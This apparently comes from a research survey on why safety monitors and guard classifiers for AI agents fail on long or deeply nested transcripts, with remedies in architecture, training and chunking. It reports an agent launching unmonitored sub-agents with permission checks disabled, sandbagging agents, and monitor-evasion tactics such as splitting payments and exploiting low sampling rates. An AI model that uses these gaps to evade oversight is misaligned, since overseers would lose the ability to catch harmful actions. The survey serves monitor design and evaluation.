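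An ordinary program can do the exact parts of a monitor's work, such as adding up 10,000 payments or matching brackets at any depth, without a mistake. In *Paranoid Monitors*, Yang and colleagues tested a similar approach on bank-transfer transcripts. They had a model extract the relevant facts into a ledger and then judge the ledger instead of the transcript. Above 50,000 tokens, the average suspicion score of malicious transcripts exceeded that of harmless ones by more than 1.5 with the ledger, compared with about 0 without it. A difference between averages doesn't give a miss rate, and the method can fail if the model leaves a payment out of the ledger. But the result shows that a monitor's trouble with long transcripts can depend on how it reads them.

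Repeated reading helps if the monitor reads often enough. Anthropic considers the test with padding on both sides less realistic because its monitor normally reads a session many times. It does so for the most common agent software, where Anthropic samples 25% of the exchanges in which the agent takes an action. For other internal traffic with signs of tool use, Anthropic samples only 0.2%. If each exchange is sampled independently and adds 1,000 tokens, an average of 3,000 tokens follow an action before the next check at the higher rate and about 500,000 at the lower rate, provided the session lasts that long. At the lower rate, an action early in a long session would therefore often be in the middle of the monitor's input. There is also a 30% chance (0.998^600) that sampling at this rate would miss a session of 600 exchanges entirely.

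The fourth premise is therefore most plausible for a guard classifier that reads an entire transcript once and answers immediately, and least plausible for a monitor that gets exact totals from a program and checks every few calls.

### A limit that applies at every length

Some dangerous transcripts look exactly like harmless ones. No training range, architecture or procedure for reading the transcript can help with these. Xu gives an upper limit for any checker that reads one transcript:

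balanced accuracy ≤ 1/2 + TV/2

Balanced accuracy again averages the shares of dangerous and harmless transcripts that the checker judges correctly. TV, the total variation distance, measures how far the two kinds of transcript differ statistically. If P₀(t) is the probability of transcript t when nothing is wrong and P₁(t) is its probability when something is, then

TV = ½ × the sum of |P₀(t) − P₁(t)| over all transcripts t

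TV is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they have no transcript in common.

To prove this, let A be the set of transcripts that the checker passes. The checker's balanced accuracy is ½[P₀(A) + 1 − P₁(A)], or ½ + ½[P₀(A) − P₁(A)]. For any set A, P₀(A) − P₁(A) is at most TV.

In Xu's experiments, an assistant gives a customer personal data that may belong to another customer. Suppose the data is a delivery address and there are four equally plausible addresses. The table shows how often each answer occurs in harmless transcripts and in two kinds of leak.

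| Answer shown | Harmless | Leak of another address | Leak that is sometimes a blood type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Address A | 25% | 25% | 20% |
| Address B | 25% | 25% | 20% |
| Address C | 25% | 25% | 20% |
| Address D | 25% | 25% | 20% |
| "O+" | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| TV | | 0 | 0.2 |
| Highest possible balanced accuracy | | 50% | 60% |

If the leak always shows another address, a checker that blocks A and B stops half the leaks and half the harmless answers, for a balanced accuracy of 50%. Every other rule also gets 50%. Adding 600,000 tokens of unrelated work doesn't change this if the work looks the same in both cases. This is why Xu's monitors stayed at chance from 2 to 64 turns, and why a model that handled long inputs better would not have helped.

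If one leak in five shows a blood type instead of an address, the best rule is to block "O+". It stops 20% of the leaks and passes every harmless answer, so its balanced accuracy is (20% + 100%) / 2 = 60%.

Monitors can also score far below the limit on very short inputs. When every leak was of the wrong type, TV was 1 and a 20-line program scored 100%, but nine language models averaged 60.9%. Adding a one-sentence question about whether the value was the right kind for the field raised the average of seven of the models from 58.9% to 83.8%. Xu concludes that most of the shortfall came from a lack of information about what to check, rather than a lack of ability. A monitor that misses an attack in a long transcript may have the same problem, so a test should include a short version of the attack.

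The bound also separates missing information from unused information. Harmless padding leaves TV practically unchanged because the original transcript is still there, so the attacks that monitors missed only after padding were detectable in principle. Removing text can never raise TV, since a checker with the full transcript could ignore the same text, but it can lower TV to 0. For example, if a sub-agent writes a script and then runs it with "python run.py", the command is identical whether the script runs tests or steals access keys, so a monitor that receives only the command can't do better than guess.

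Giving a monitor information from outside the transcript can get around the limit. Xu gave six models the customer's true address and a rule for comparing it with the answer, and all six scored 100%. Running the request a second time is easier than obtaining the true value, but the operator has to decide what to compare between the runs. Monitors that compared only the requested value caught 99.7% of leaks in that value and 1.4% of leaks elsewhere in the answer. Comparing everything caught 90.4% of the leaks elsewhere, but also flagged 75.7% of harmless traffic.

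### What a valid test has to report

Showing that a checker works on long inputs requires measuring its miss rate and false-alarm rate at each length, with one fixed threshold. Anthropic's April figures include detection rates at several lengths, but only a single flag rate for ordinary traffic of all lengths. A monitor that flagged 1% of that traffic overall could still flag 10% of the longest sessions.

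Testers should also report results separately for each attack position. In Anthropic's MonitorBench test, detection with reasoning fell from 63% to 32% when padding was placed on both sides of the attack instead of only before it. The total length also doubled, so a cleaner test would keep the total at 400,000 tokens and move only the attack. When testing depth, testers should also hold length constant and report nesting depth, dependency depth and layers of sub-agents separately, because a checker may handle one and fail on another.

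Every dangerous transcript should have a harmless counterpart of the same length and depth that differs only in what makes the action dangerous. For a disabled firewall, the counterpart could be a session in which the user asked for the change. Without such counterparts, the checker may learn or exploit a clue unrelated to danger. In Xu's first benchmark, the leaked value was the larger or later one in 25 of 28 comparable pairs, even though two leading language models had approved all 40 scenarios. Correcting this flaw overturned three of the paper's original findings. Testers can look for such clues with simple programs that ignore the content and guess from, for example, length or position alone.

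Padded transcripts show the effect of length most clearly because the attack stays the same, but natural ones are needed to show whether the result holds when earlier work leads up to the attack. *LOCA-bench* (2026), a benchmark of agents' performance, keeps the task fixed and enlarges the environment that the agent has to explore, so the context grows through the agent's own work. A monitoring test could use this method as a compromise between padded and natural transcripts, placing the same attack in a small code base and a large one.

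The time a person needs to complete a task is a poor substitute for measuring the transcript. *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026), by METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, found no convincing correlation between this time and how easy the agent was to monitor. METR thinks the small and uniform set of tasks is a likely reason, so a larger study might still find a correlation.

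Such a test needs many transcripts. Even if a checker misses none of 100 attacks, its true miss rate could plausibly be as high as 3%. Testing five lengths, three depths and three positions makes 45 combinations, or 4,500 attacks at 100 per combination. Varying one factor at a time from a common starting point needs only nine combinations, or 900 attacks, but can't show whether depth raises the miss rate more in long transcripts than in short ones.

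### What developers disclose

Much less than this has been published. As far as GovAI knows, only Anthropic and OpenAI have published anything about offline monitoring of their internal agents. OpenAI reports that its monitor flags every transcript that employees flagged independently. GovAI points out that this is weak evidence if employees notice only obvious cases.

Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag synthetic attacks. GovAI objects that later filters can discard a flagged transcript before a person sees it. In one test of this, described in Anthropic's April report, four of five attack transcripts got through the filter. With only five transcripts, the true share could be anywhere from about 28% to 99%. The filter removes 95% of what the monitor flags, and it held back two real incidents in which Mythos Preview had accidentally deleted many computing jobs.

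GovAI asks companies to report four things:

1. The share of model outputs that they monitor, for each type of deployment.
2. The share of synthetic attacks that reach human reviewers.
3. The share of those that reviewers escalate.
4. The time between an attack and its detection.

It also asks them to make their synthetic attacks resemble plausible real ones, because results on unrealistic attacks are weak evidence about real attacks.

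A monitor can't catch anything in a session it never reads. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a commentary on the company's later report, the cyber incidents that led Anthropic to raise its estimate of misalignment risk all occurred in traffic sampled at 0.2%. In another case, an agent started unmonitored sub-agents with permission checks turned off, and Anthropic found out only because one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* says the company has extended offline monitoring to most other internal use of agents based on its frontier models.

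GovAI's recommendations do not mention length or depth, but realistic attacks would have to include both, because an agent that works for days has most of its opportunities for harm late in a session or inside a sub-agent. Realistic attacks would also have to include clever strategies. A METR staff member who spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring found a strategy that the monitor almost never detected, with or without written reasoning. Averaging the results with those from easier attacks would hide this failure.

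## Changes to architecture and training that extend length or depth

A developer whose checker fails on long or deeply nested inputs can try changing the model. Researchers have tried new position encodings, different training, repeated layers and built-in stacks. Most measured how well the changed model predicts text, finds a hidden item or solves a small synthetic task, so their results are only indirect evidence about checkers.

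Making these changes requires access to the model's weights. The developer of a guard classifier can start from an open model that already has one of the changes, or add some of them through further training. An operator whose LLM monitor runs on a commercial model usually can't. An activation probe needs retraining after any such change, because the change alters the hidden states the probe reads.

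### Position as distance or rotation

The first transformers added a position vector to each token's vector. Relative encodings instead make attention depend on the distance between two tokens. One of these, ALiBi, subtracts a penalty that grows with distance. *Position Encoding in Transformers* (2026) gives the relevance score between tokens i and j as

score(i, j) = q(i)·k(j) / √d − m·|i − j|

Here q(i) and k(j) are vectors that the layer computes from the two tokens, d is the number of entries in each vector, and m is a slope that differs between attention heads. The formula works at any distance, but it strongly favors recent text. A head with a slope of 0.004 subtracts 400 from the score of a command 100,000 tokens back, so it gives that command practically no attention.

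Rotary encoding, or RoPE, is now the default. According to *When Attention Goes Blind* (2026), one explanation is that it did better than ALiBi in later comparisons. RoPE splits q and k into pairs of numbers and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. Position then affects the score only through the difference between the two tokens' angles, which is proportional to the distance between them. Pair j rotates by base^(−2j/d) radians per token, where the base is usually 10,000, so the first pairs turn quickly and the last ones very slowly.

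The slow pairs cause problems on long inputs. If a pair needs 40,000 tokens for a full turn, training on inputs of 4,000 tokens covers angles only up to 36°. Two tokens that are 16,000 apart differ by 144°, an angle that never occurred in training. A pair that turns once every 40 tokens, however, goes through all its angles many times during training. Lévy, Videau and colleagues (2026), in *RoPE is Dead, Long Live RoPE*, calculate that in a typical setup, 18 of 64 pairs don't complete a turn within a training length of 4,096 tokens.

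Rescaling slows the rotation. If the slow pair turns at a quarter of its speed, a distance of 16,000 tokens produces 36°, the angle that 4,000 tokens produced in training. But a distance of 4,000 now produces 9°, which 1,000 tokens produced in training. The popular method YaRN limits this distortion by leaving the fast pairs almost unchanged. In *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings*, Gelberg, Eguchi and colleagues (2025) argue that some distortion is unavoidable, because any rescaling has to compress the slow rotations, and attention heads that match tokens by content rely mainly on those.

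In a test on inputs up to twice its training length, a model with YaRN predicted text as well as before but couldn't find information far from the end, much as if the software had cut the input to the training length. A developer who checked only text prediction would conclude that the extension worked.

### Removing the slow rotations, or all positions

To compare several position encodings, Lévy and colleagues trained otherwise identical billion-parameter models on sequences of 4,096 tokens. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Between positions 2,000 and 4,000, the models trained with an encoding all scored 17.2 to 17.5, and a model without one scored 21.0. Between positions 8,000 and 16,000, the model with RoPE exceeded 450 even with a larger base, which slows RoPE's rotations, and the model without an encoding did even worse.

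Two encodings, HoPE and DaRoPE, stayed near 19 at those positions. Both keep the fast rotations. HoPE removes the slow ones, while DaRoPE, the paper's own method, keeps them but replaces the token's position there with a number computed largely from the token's content. That number is always within the trained range, and tokens with related content can count as close together even if they are far apart. YaRN did about as well beyond the training length but was worse within it, at 19.1.

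The researchers then trained a model of about 50 billion parameters with each encoding, again on inputs of 4,096 tokens. On tasks with inputs up to 32,000 tokens, DaRoPE averaged 27.7 and HoPE 26.1. About two thirds of the difference came from questions that require combining several documents, where DaRoPE scored 21.1 and HoPE 14.6. Processing a prompt took only about 3% longer with DaRoPE than with RoPE.

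A better position encoding may also help within the training length. In one test, a billion-parameter model read a codeword for a topic, then up to 2,048 unrelated tokens, then a wrong codeword, and had to give the first codeword. At the longest distance, the model was right 88.1% of the time with DaRoPE and 77.6% with RoPE using the larger base. With standard-base RoPE, the model favored the right codeword in its middle layers but the wrong one by the last layer. This resembles the failure of the monitors that detected a malicious command when the transcript ended there but missed it once more text followed, although the cause may be different.

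Every encoding still did poorly when the input contained many similar items. When the input listed 256 keys with their values and asked for the value of one key, accuracy was 30.5% with DaRoPE and at most 7.25% with the other encodings. A long coding session can contain thousands of similar commands.

A language model can also work without positional encoding, because each token attends only to earlier ones and the model can infer the order from that, but it learns more slowly. Gelberg and colleagues therefore train with RoPE, then remove it and continue training briefly at the original length, a method they call DroPE. They tested models with half a billion parameters at twice their training length. The table shows how often each model retrieved hidden items.

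| Encoding | Several keys | One key among many | All values for one key |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoPE | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| RoPE with YaRN | 17.8% | 0.5% | 14.6% |
| ALiBi | 5.2% | 0% | 1.1% |
| None from the start | 9.2% | 36.2% | 21.4% |
| DroPE | 28.0% | 41.6% | 23.3% |

DroPE did best, but it still failed more than half the time on inputs only twice as long as those in training. It also worked on Llama 2 7B, which is about the size of many guard classifiers. The model averaged 26.1 on three long-document tasks, compared with 21.9 for the better of two rescaling methods. That score came after further training on 20 billion tokens, which is a large run for a team that only wants to fine-tune a guard.

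Neither study tested a safety checker, and retrieval scores don't show how often a checker would raise a false alarm.

### Random positions

Another remedy gives short training inputs the position numbers of long ones. A five-token input might get the positions 3, 41, 187, 302 and 466, so the model trains on large positions and distances without processing long inputs. *Randomized Positional Encodings Boost Length Generalization of Transformers* (2023) introduced this method and tested models trained on sequences of up to 40 symbols on sequences of up to 500. Training ran at 168 steps per second, compared with 22 when training on sequences of up to 500.

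A newer version draws fractional positions. *Position Encoding with Random Float Sampling Enhances Length Generalization of Transformers* (2026) reports that this improved even ALiBi on every task, though by less than it improved RoPE and sinusoidal encodings.

Random positions don't help with tasks such as PARITY. Huang and colleagues' transformers failed on it even when trained with varied positions. Rescaling RoPE has the same limitation. *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly* (2024) points out that a longer context doesn't necessarily help on tasks where the model has to learn an algorithm. The experiments with random positions used synthetic tasks, so they don't show whether a safety checker would benefit.

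### Dropout, and why longer training can hurt

During training, a model can also lose its ability to handle long inputs. Vasylenko, Lindemann and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization Needs Proper Regularization*, trained transformers with 400 million parameters on inputs of 2,000 tokens and regularly tested them on inputs of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens from RULER, a long-input benchmark of retrieval and related tasks.

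With weight decay, a standard technique that shrinks the model's weights slightly at every step, the RULER score peaked after 12,000 to 28,000 steps and then fell. Without weight decay, the peak came at 44,000 steps and was 55% higher, but the score dropped to almost half of that by the end of training. The researchers describe this as overfitting to the training length.

Dropout reduced the problem. During training, it sets a randomly chosen share p of the numbers inside the network to zero and divides the rest by 1 − p, which keeps their average the same. At 44,000 steps, the RULER score was 60% higher with dropout than with neither dropout nor weight decay.

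The position of dropout within a layer turned out to matter. Common implementations apply it before normalization, the step that divides a token's numbers by their typical size. Dropout leaves their average unchanged but increases their typical size, because the numbers that remain are larger. Normalization therefore divides by too much during training, and the average that reaches the next step is too small by a factor of

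1 / √(1 + κ·p / (1 − p))

where κ compares the squared size of the numbers that dropout acts on with that of the whole input to normalization. With p = 0.3 and κ = 0.5, the average in training is about 91% of its value in normal use. Applying dropout after normalization avoids this mismatch. Vasylenko and colleagues also developed a variant, VPAD, that largely preserves the spread of the numbers as well.

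They tested all this on SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, starting from a version trained on 4,000-token sequences. They restricted attention in the layers with rotary encoding to the most recent 4,000 tokens, left the layers without positional encoding unchanged, and then trained the model on another billion tokens at the same sequence length. The versions with dropout used p = 0.3. The table shows RULER scores.

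| Version | 4,000 tokens | 8,000 | 16,000 | 32,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 83.5 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Restricted attention, no dropout | 83.5 | 1.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Dropout before normalization | 76.1 | 22.5 | 2.1 | 0.9 |
| Dropout after normalization | 74.1 | 50.6 | 40.2 | 25.5 |
| VPAD | 77.8 | 54.3 | 44.1 | 27.4 |

VPAD lowered the score by 5.7 points at the trained length but raised it from about 1 to 54 at 8,000 tokens. Even with VPAD, the score fell steeply between those two lengths. On the simplest retrieval task, the same model found a single hidden item 99.2% of the time at 256,000 tokens, 64 times its training length, so testing on that task alone would have made the model look far better at handling long inputs than it is.

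These gains may also depend on the changes to attention. The smaller models used an encoding designed for long inputs, and SmolLM3's rotary layers were restricted, so the results don't show that dropout would help an ordinary RoPE model with long inputs. Dropout also helped Mamba2, which isn't a transformer and stores what it has read in a fixed-size memory. It roughly doubled Mamba2's RULER score at four times its training length.

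### Training on longer text

The usual approach is to continue training on longer documents, often in stages, as with TuringLLM. Training in stages reduces computation because ordinary attention compares every pair of tokens. A 128,000-token input has 32 times as many tokens as a 4,000-token input, but about 1,000 times as many pairs.

Vasylenko and colleagues compared this approach with dropout. SmolLM3's developers had extended its training length to 64,000 tokens by training it on a further 100 billion tokens. The researchers instead trained the version from before that extension on 1.5 billion tokens at a length of 8,000, with VPAD and attention scaling. Attention scaling multiplies the relevance scores by a factor that depends on the input's length. In the hypothetical coding session, doubling all the scores would raise the dangerous command's lead from 4.6 to 9.2 points. The command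 would then keep half of the attention when the transcript grows from 6,000 to 600,000 tokens.

The table shows scores on a task in which the model learns from many examples in its prompt. Longer inputs contain more examples, so scores can rise with length.

| Input | Long training | Long training and YaRN | VPAD and attention scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 54.5 | 48.1 | 62.5 |
| 64,000 | 78.2 | 76.9 | 72.8 |
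| 128,000 | 4.6 | 83.3 | 74.1 |
| 256,000 | 0.0 | 77.2 | 76.6 |
| 512,000 | 0.0 | 57.4 | 76.2 |

The model with long training was better at the longest length it had trained on but collapsed at twice that length. YaRN postponed the decline. The version with VPAD and attention scaling hardly declined, and without the scaling it scored about eight points lower at 512,000 tokens. Long training looks like the better choice for a checker that will never receive more than 64,000 tokens. If the maximum transcript length is unknown, a model that declines gradually is safer.

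Training on long inputs has also been the most useful of these remedies in direct tests of checkers. It largely fixed Google DeepMind's attention probe, and AprielGuard did well on inputs up to its training length. The fine-tuned GPT-4.1 monitor improved mainly on attacks like those in its training data. Attention scaling is closely related to the sharpening that Chen and colleagues applied to guard classifiers.

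Vasylenko and colleagues did not test dropout on a checker, but their results raise the concern that fine-tuning guard classifiers, which is done on short text, might weaken the base model's ability to handle long inputs. A developer could check this by running the same long retrieval test before and after fine-tuning.

### Looped transformers

A looped transformer applies the same layers several times. A model that runs three layers 14 times performs 42 layers of processing with the weights of only three. Looping could help with chains in which each step needs the previous step's result, because the number of passes can grow with the length of the chain.

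In *Beyond the Training Horizon*, Liang, Jin and Pan (2026) studied how small looped models follow such chains. In their main task, the model gets a starting point and a list of relations. For example, it might start at Ana and follow "manager", "office" and "city". Ana's manager is Ben, Ben's office is in Building 4, and Building 4 is in Leeds. Training rewarded only the final answer, and no training input had more than 11 relations.

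The researchers compared two existing designs, which solved the task in different ways:

- **Fixed position.** The first design makes as many passes as the input has tokens. It keeps the current result at one position near the end. In each pass, that position attends to the next relation and updates the result from Ana to Ben, then to Building 4, then to Leeds.
- **Moving front.** The second design trains with varying numbers of passes. It stores each result at the relation that produced it, so Ben appears at "manager" and Building 4 at "office". Later positions build on earlier ones as the passes continue.

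The first design still got every intermediate result right on inputs with 14 relations, but with 29 relations it got only 5.5% of steps 12 to 19 right. When the researchers replaced the state at the fixed position with the state from a run on the first 19 relations alone, accuracy on the same steps rose to 83.6%. The steps were identical in both runs, so the longer input had disrupted a calculation the model could otherwise do.

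In the second design, additional passes could make a stored result useless for the next step. The researchers could still identify the stored entity 96.9% of the time, but the probability that the model gave to the correct next result fell from 0.650 to 0.038. Neither design recovered reliably from a mistake, so an early error usually affected everything after it.

A correct final answer also didn't prove that the model had followed the whole chain. In another task, the model repeatedly multiplies a number, adds 1 and keeps the remainder after division by 50. If it multiplies by 10 and then by 5, the starting value s no longer affects the result, because 5 × (10s + 1) + 1 = 50s + 6, which always leaves a remainder of 6. A model can ignore everything before those two steps and still be right. A test of safety checkers on long call chains would need to rule out similar shortcuts, such as a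 last call that looks suspicious by itself.

*Looped Language Models Improve Compositional Tool Calling* (Popescu, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò, 2026) tested larger looped models on writing tool calls. The main models were Ouro-1.4B and Ouro-2.6B, which make up to four passes per token. On NESTFUL, Basu and colleagues' benchmark of dependent calls, Ouro-2.6B succeeded on 37.1% of tasks, compared with 9.5% for Llama-3.2-3B and 6.3% for Qwen3-4B after the same fine-tuning.

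The gap overstates the benefit of looping, because that fine-tuning apparently worked poorly on Qwen. The developers' own instruction-tuned version of Qwen3-4B succeeded on 29.2% of tasks, and the 8-billion-parameter version on 34.5%. Adding loops to an existing model gives a fairer comparison. On BFCL, a benchmark that includes single calls and sets of independent calls, this improved Llama-3.2-1B from 21.4% to 32.9% and OLMo-2-1B from 39.1% to 41.8%. Both remained much weaker than Ouro on nested calls.

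Popescu and colleagues then varied the number of passes without changing the model. In one NESTFUL task, Ouro-1.4B had to turn a list of numbers into text and then clean up the text. After one pass, it wrote a single call to a function that didn't exist. After two passes, it wrote both calls but got the first function wrong. After three, it got the whole chain right.

The gains from additional passes eventually leveled off. Ouro-2.6B improved little on BFCL after three passes. Ouro-1.4B stopped improving earlier on simple single calls than on tasks with several calls. When the number of passes could vary by token, the models kept most of the benefit with fewer passes, and Ouro-2.6B matched its four-pass result on NESTFUL.

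These results are weak evidence that looping extends dependency depth. The calls in BFCL don't depend on one another, the NESTFUL scores combine chains of different depths, and Ouro never made more passes than in training. The models also wrote calls instead of judging them. Looping might still suit a guard classifier that answers without written reasoning, since it adds rounds of processing without adding text, but neither study tested that.

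### Transformers with a stack

A stack lets a program match brackets at any depth, so several researchers have built one into a transformer. *Pushdown Layers* (Murty, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) adds a record of how deeply each earlier token is nested in the phrases completed so far. After "The dog is", the record is 1, 1, 0, because "The dog" forms a phrase and "is" doesn't belong to one yet. Attention can use these numbers to skip completed phrases and focus on those still open.

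Six-layer models trained on strings with 20 types of bracket, nested up to 10 deep, had to choose the correct closing bracket at depths of 15 to 50. Their accuracy was 68.3% with the new layers and 40.6% without them. The layers also raised accuracy from 14.1% to 42.9% when the matching bracket was 300 brackets away.

The method needs training text with its phrase structure marked, which an ordinary parser can do for code and JSON. Memory is a bigger obstacle, and it makes a method meant for deep nesting much harder to use on long transcripts. A standard attention layer stores one key vector per token, but a Pushdown Layer needs a separate version for every pair of tokens, so an input of 10,000 tokens requires 10,000 times as many key vectors.

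Later designs store the stack differently. *A Transformer with Stack Attention* (2024) uses attention over the input tokens to indicate where the top of the stack is. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *StackTrans*, place a stack of hidden states between the layers and leave attention unchanged. At each step, the model mixes three operations:

new top = push × current state + pop × second item + keep × old top

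The three weights add up to 1, so the model can learn them gradually instead of choosing a single operation. StackTrans added 16% to training time and 12% to memory use.

Small StackTrans models and standard transformers were trained on inputs of up to 40 tokens and tested on inputs of up to 500. StackTrans raised accuracy from the standard transformer's 50% to 100% on PARITY, from 55% to 100% on reversing a string, and from 30% to 60% on nested arithmetic. Both got 48% on binary addition. These figures come from the best of ten training runs and measure accuracy per output token, so a typical run might do worse and a long answer could still contain mistakes.

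StackTrans is also less like a true stack than its name suggests. Its stack holds 24 items and discards the rest. To speed up training, the model runs the stack through the layers separately for each token and doesn't carry it from one token to the next. *Transcript-Managed Transformers* (2026) concludes that the version used in practice has only the power of a finite-state machine, which can't match brackets at unlimited depth. The model probably relies heavily on attention to reverse strings of several hundred symbols.

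None of these stack experiments involved a safety checker. For correctly written JSON or code, using an ordinary program to handle the nesting is simpler than building a stack into the model.

### Extensions achieved and tests on checkers

| Remedy | Task tested | Extension achieved | Evidence on checkers |
|---|---|---|---|
| YaRN | Text prediction and retrieval | Good prediction at 4 times the training length, poor retrieval at twice | No checker in the two comparisons |
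| HoPE and DaRoPE | Text prediction | Stable from 4,096 to 16,000 tokens | No checker tested |
| DroPE | Retrieval | 23% to 42% success at twice the training length | No checker tested |
| Random positions | Synthetic tasks | From 40 to 500 symbols | No checker tested |
| Dropout (VPAD) | RULER | From 4,000 to 32,000 tokens, with the score falling from 78 to 27 | No checker tested |
| VPAD and attention scaling | Learning from examples in the prompt | From 8,000 to 512,000 tokens without a decline | Indirect: sharpening helped guards but raised false alarms |
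| Training on long text | Learning from examples in the prompt | Good up to the new length of 64,000 tokens, near zero at twice that | Direct: strong for a probe and AprielGuard, mixed for GPT-4.1 |
| Looped transformers | Chains of relations | From 11 to 14 steps, with failure by 29 | None: the larger models wrote tool calls |
| Pushdown Layers | Closing brackets | From depth 10 to depths of 15 to 50, with 68% accuracy | No checker tested |
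| StackTrans | Synthetic tasks | From 40 to 500 tokens on some tasks | No checker tested |

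## Dividing the transcript so that each judgement stays short

An operator can keep every input within the range of lengths that a checker already handles, instead of trying to extend that range. This requires no access to the model's weights, so it also works with commercial models. Each of the four main methods withholds some information from the model that gives the verdict.

| Method | What the judging model reads | What can get lost |
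|---|---|---|
| Chunking | One piece of the transcript at a time | Connections between pieces |
| Running summary | The next action and a short record of earlier ones | Details that seemed unimportant when the summary was written |
| Fact extraction (a "ledger") | A list of facts relevant to a particular rule | Facts that the instructions don't ask for or the extracting model overlooks |
| Separate checks of sub-agents | One sub-agent's transcript | The user's request and the work of other sub-agents |

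### When splitting a long text helps

Splitting a text makes each piece easier to read, but it can separate facts that belong together, and the step that combines the partial answers can make mistakes. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?*, express the result as a product:

share of the ideal score retained = task × merging × model

Here "task" is the share of the ideal score that would remain if every piece got a perfect answer and an ideal model combined them. "Merging" is the share that remains when a real model combines the answers, and "model" is the share that remains when the pieces get real answers. If the three values are 0.9, 0.95 and 0.9, splitting retains 77% of the ideal score. Splitting is worth doing if reading the whole text at once would retain less.

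Xu and colleagues prove that, beyond some length, splitting an input works better than reading it whole if two conditions hold. The loss from a single reading, measured as the negative logarithm of the share of performance retained, must grow faster than the length, and each piece must add at most a fixed loss. A yes-or-no checker can't keep meeting the first condition as inputs get longer, because guessing gives a balanced accuracy of 50%, which limits the loss. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that splitting will eventually help such a checker.

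In the experiments, five models from 2024 worked on texts of 128,000 tokens, divided into pieces of 1,000 to 64,000 tokens. Splitting helped with summarizing, answering questions about a text, and finding a number by its rank in a list, such as the fifth smallest. It made little difference when the task was to look up a value, and it didn't work for identifying characters from a long dialogue, where the clues were spread over the whole script.

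The best piece size depended on the model and the task. In one question-answering task, Llama-3.1-70B scored 0.63 with pieces of 16,000 tokens and 0.55 with pieces of 2,000. In the two tasks where the researchers chose the size by trying each one on ten documents, all three models scored within 0.01 of their best.

Dividing a transcript also requires keeping enough information from each piece to judge the whole. Suppose the task is to find the second-smallest number in a list split into two pieces, one containing 3, 8, 9 and the other 5, 7, 12. Keeping only the second-smallest number from each piece gives 8 and 7, which loses the correct answer, 5. The two smallest numbers from each piece are needed. A safety checker that reports only "safe" or "unsafe" for each piece can lose information in the same way.

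### Chunking transcripts of underperforming agents

A small experiment from 2026 tested chunking on 553 transcripts of up to 150,000 tokens from MALT, METR's collection of agent transcripts. The agent behaved normally in 293 of them and sandbagged (deliberately performed below its ability) in the rest. GPT-4.1 mini scored each transcript from 0 to 100, first as a whole and then in pieces of 20 consecutive messages, with the highest piece score used as the transcript's score. The threshold for flagging a transcript was 50.

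| What the agent did | Share of whole-transcript misses that chunking caught |
|---|---|
| Solved only part of the task | About 93% |
| Pretended to be a weaker model | About 86% |
| Refused to do the task | About 45% |
| Sabotaged the task | Slight gain |
| Reasoned about things the task didn't require | None |
| Gave up | None |

With one exception, chunking caught everything the whole-transcript monitor caught. GPT-4.1 mini accepts a million tokens, so the whole transcripts fit easily. One possible explanation is that the sandbagging was concentrated in a few messages, which the rest of the transcript diluted, but the experiment didn't measure this.

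In the last two categories, both monitors gave all 70 transcripts scores near zero. Chunking can't help if the monitor also fails to detect the behavior in a short piece.

The chunked monitor missed some harmful transcripts but raised no false alarms on the 293 harmless ones. Its true false-alarm rate could still be about 1%, and would tend to rise with the number of pieces per transcript, as it does for probes that take a maximum.

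The experiment was a 30-hour project that used one threshold, one piece size and one small, older model. The percentages cover only misses, in categories of about 50 transcripts each. In almost all of the sandbagging transcripts, researchers had told the agent to sandbag, so the results may not carry over to agents that do it on their own.

Cutting a transcript into fixed pieces of 20 messages can separate a tool call from its result. *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026) describes a tool for rating the quality of agent transcripts that avoids this by cutting only at safe points, such as after a tool result or at a new user message. The tool also carries a memory from one piece to the next. Letting the pieces overlap may not be enough. When Xu and colleagues added an overlap of 1,000 tokens, the benefits were mixed and mostly small. An operator can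 also repeat the user's request at the start of every piece, so that each piece at least includes the agent's task.

### Three payments that break a rule only together

None of these precautions helps if the harm consists of several steps that are each acceptable. *Paranoid Monitors* (Yang et al.) gives the example of an agent that makes three payments of $3,100 instead of one prohibited payment of $9,500. The three payments total only $9,300, so they would pass a check for totals above $9,500.

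Suppose a slightly stricter rule requires approval once payments to one recipient total more than $9,000. An operator divides a 600,000-token transcript into 20 pieces, and the payments fall into pieces 3, 11 and 18.

| Piece | Payment | Verdict on this piece alone | Total in the ledger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $3,100 | Safe | $3,100 |
| 11 | $3,100 | Safe | $6,200 |
| 18 | $3,100 | Safe | $9,300, over the limit |

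Each verdict is correct for its piece, but no rule for combining them can detect the violation, because three permitted payments to different people would produce the same verdicts.

If a ledger records the recipient and amount of every payment, an ordinary program can find the violation by adding up the amounts. A running summary can also work, but not if it records only that the agent "paid several invoices".

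However, the ledger has to be complete. If the extracting model has a 95% chance of recording each payment, independently of the others, it records all three 86% of the time. An agent could also split the same $9,300 into ten payments of $930. The model would then record all ten only 60% of the time, and missing any one would leave a total of $8,370, which is below the limit.

### How well ledgers worked

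Yang and colleagues started with harmless transcripts in which an agent reads a user's emails, works out how much she owes her friends and pays them. They added email and file searches to produce transcripts in six length ranges, from under 10,000 tokens to over 50,000. They then inserted one of four kinds of violation at the beginning, middle or end:

| What the monitor has to do | Example of a violation |
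|---|---|
| Find a detail | The agent pays an email address that differs by one letter from the one requested |
| Track a role | The user asks the agent to pay the logistics lead. A file says this is Jake, but the agent pays Olivia |
| Add up payments | The agent makes three payments of $3,100 instead of a prohibited one of $9,500 |
| Apply a restriction | The user allows payments only for "resort", but the agent uses the "dining" budget |

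An ordinary monitor read the whole transcript and rated it from 1 (not suspicious) to 5. The researchers compared the average ratings of violating and harmless transcripts.

With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the monitor, the gap between these averages shrank as transcripts got longer, most sharply for the changed address and the split payments. For the other two kinds of violation, the gap was small at every length, so length was not the main problem there.

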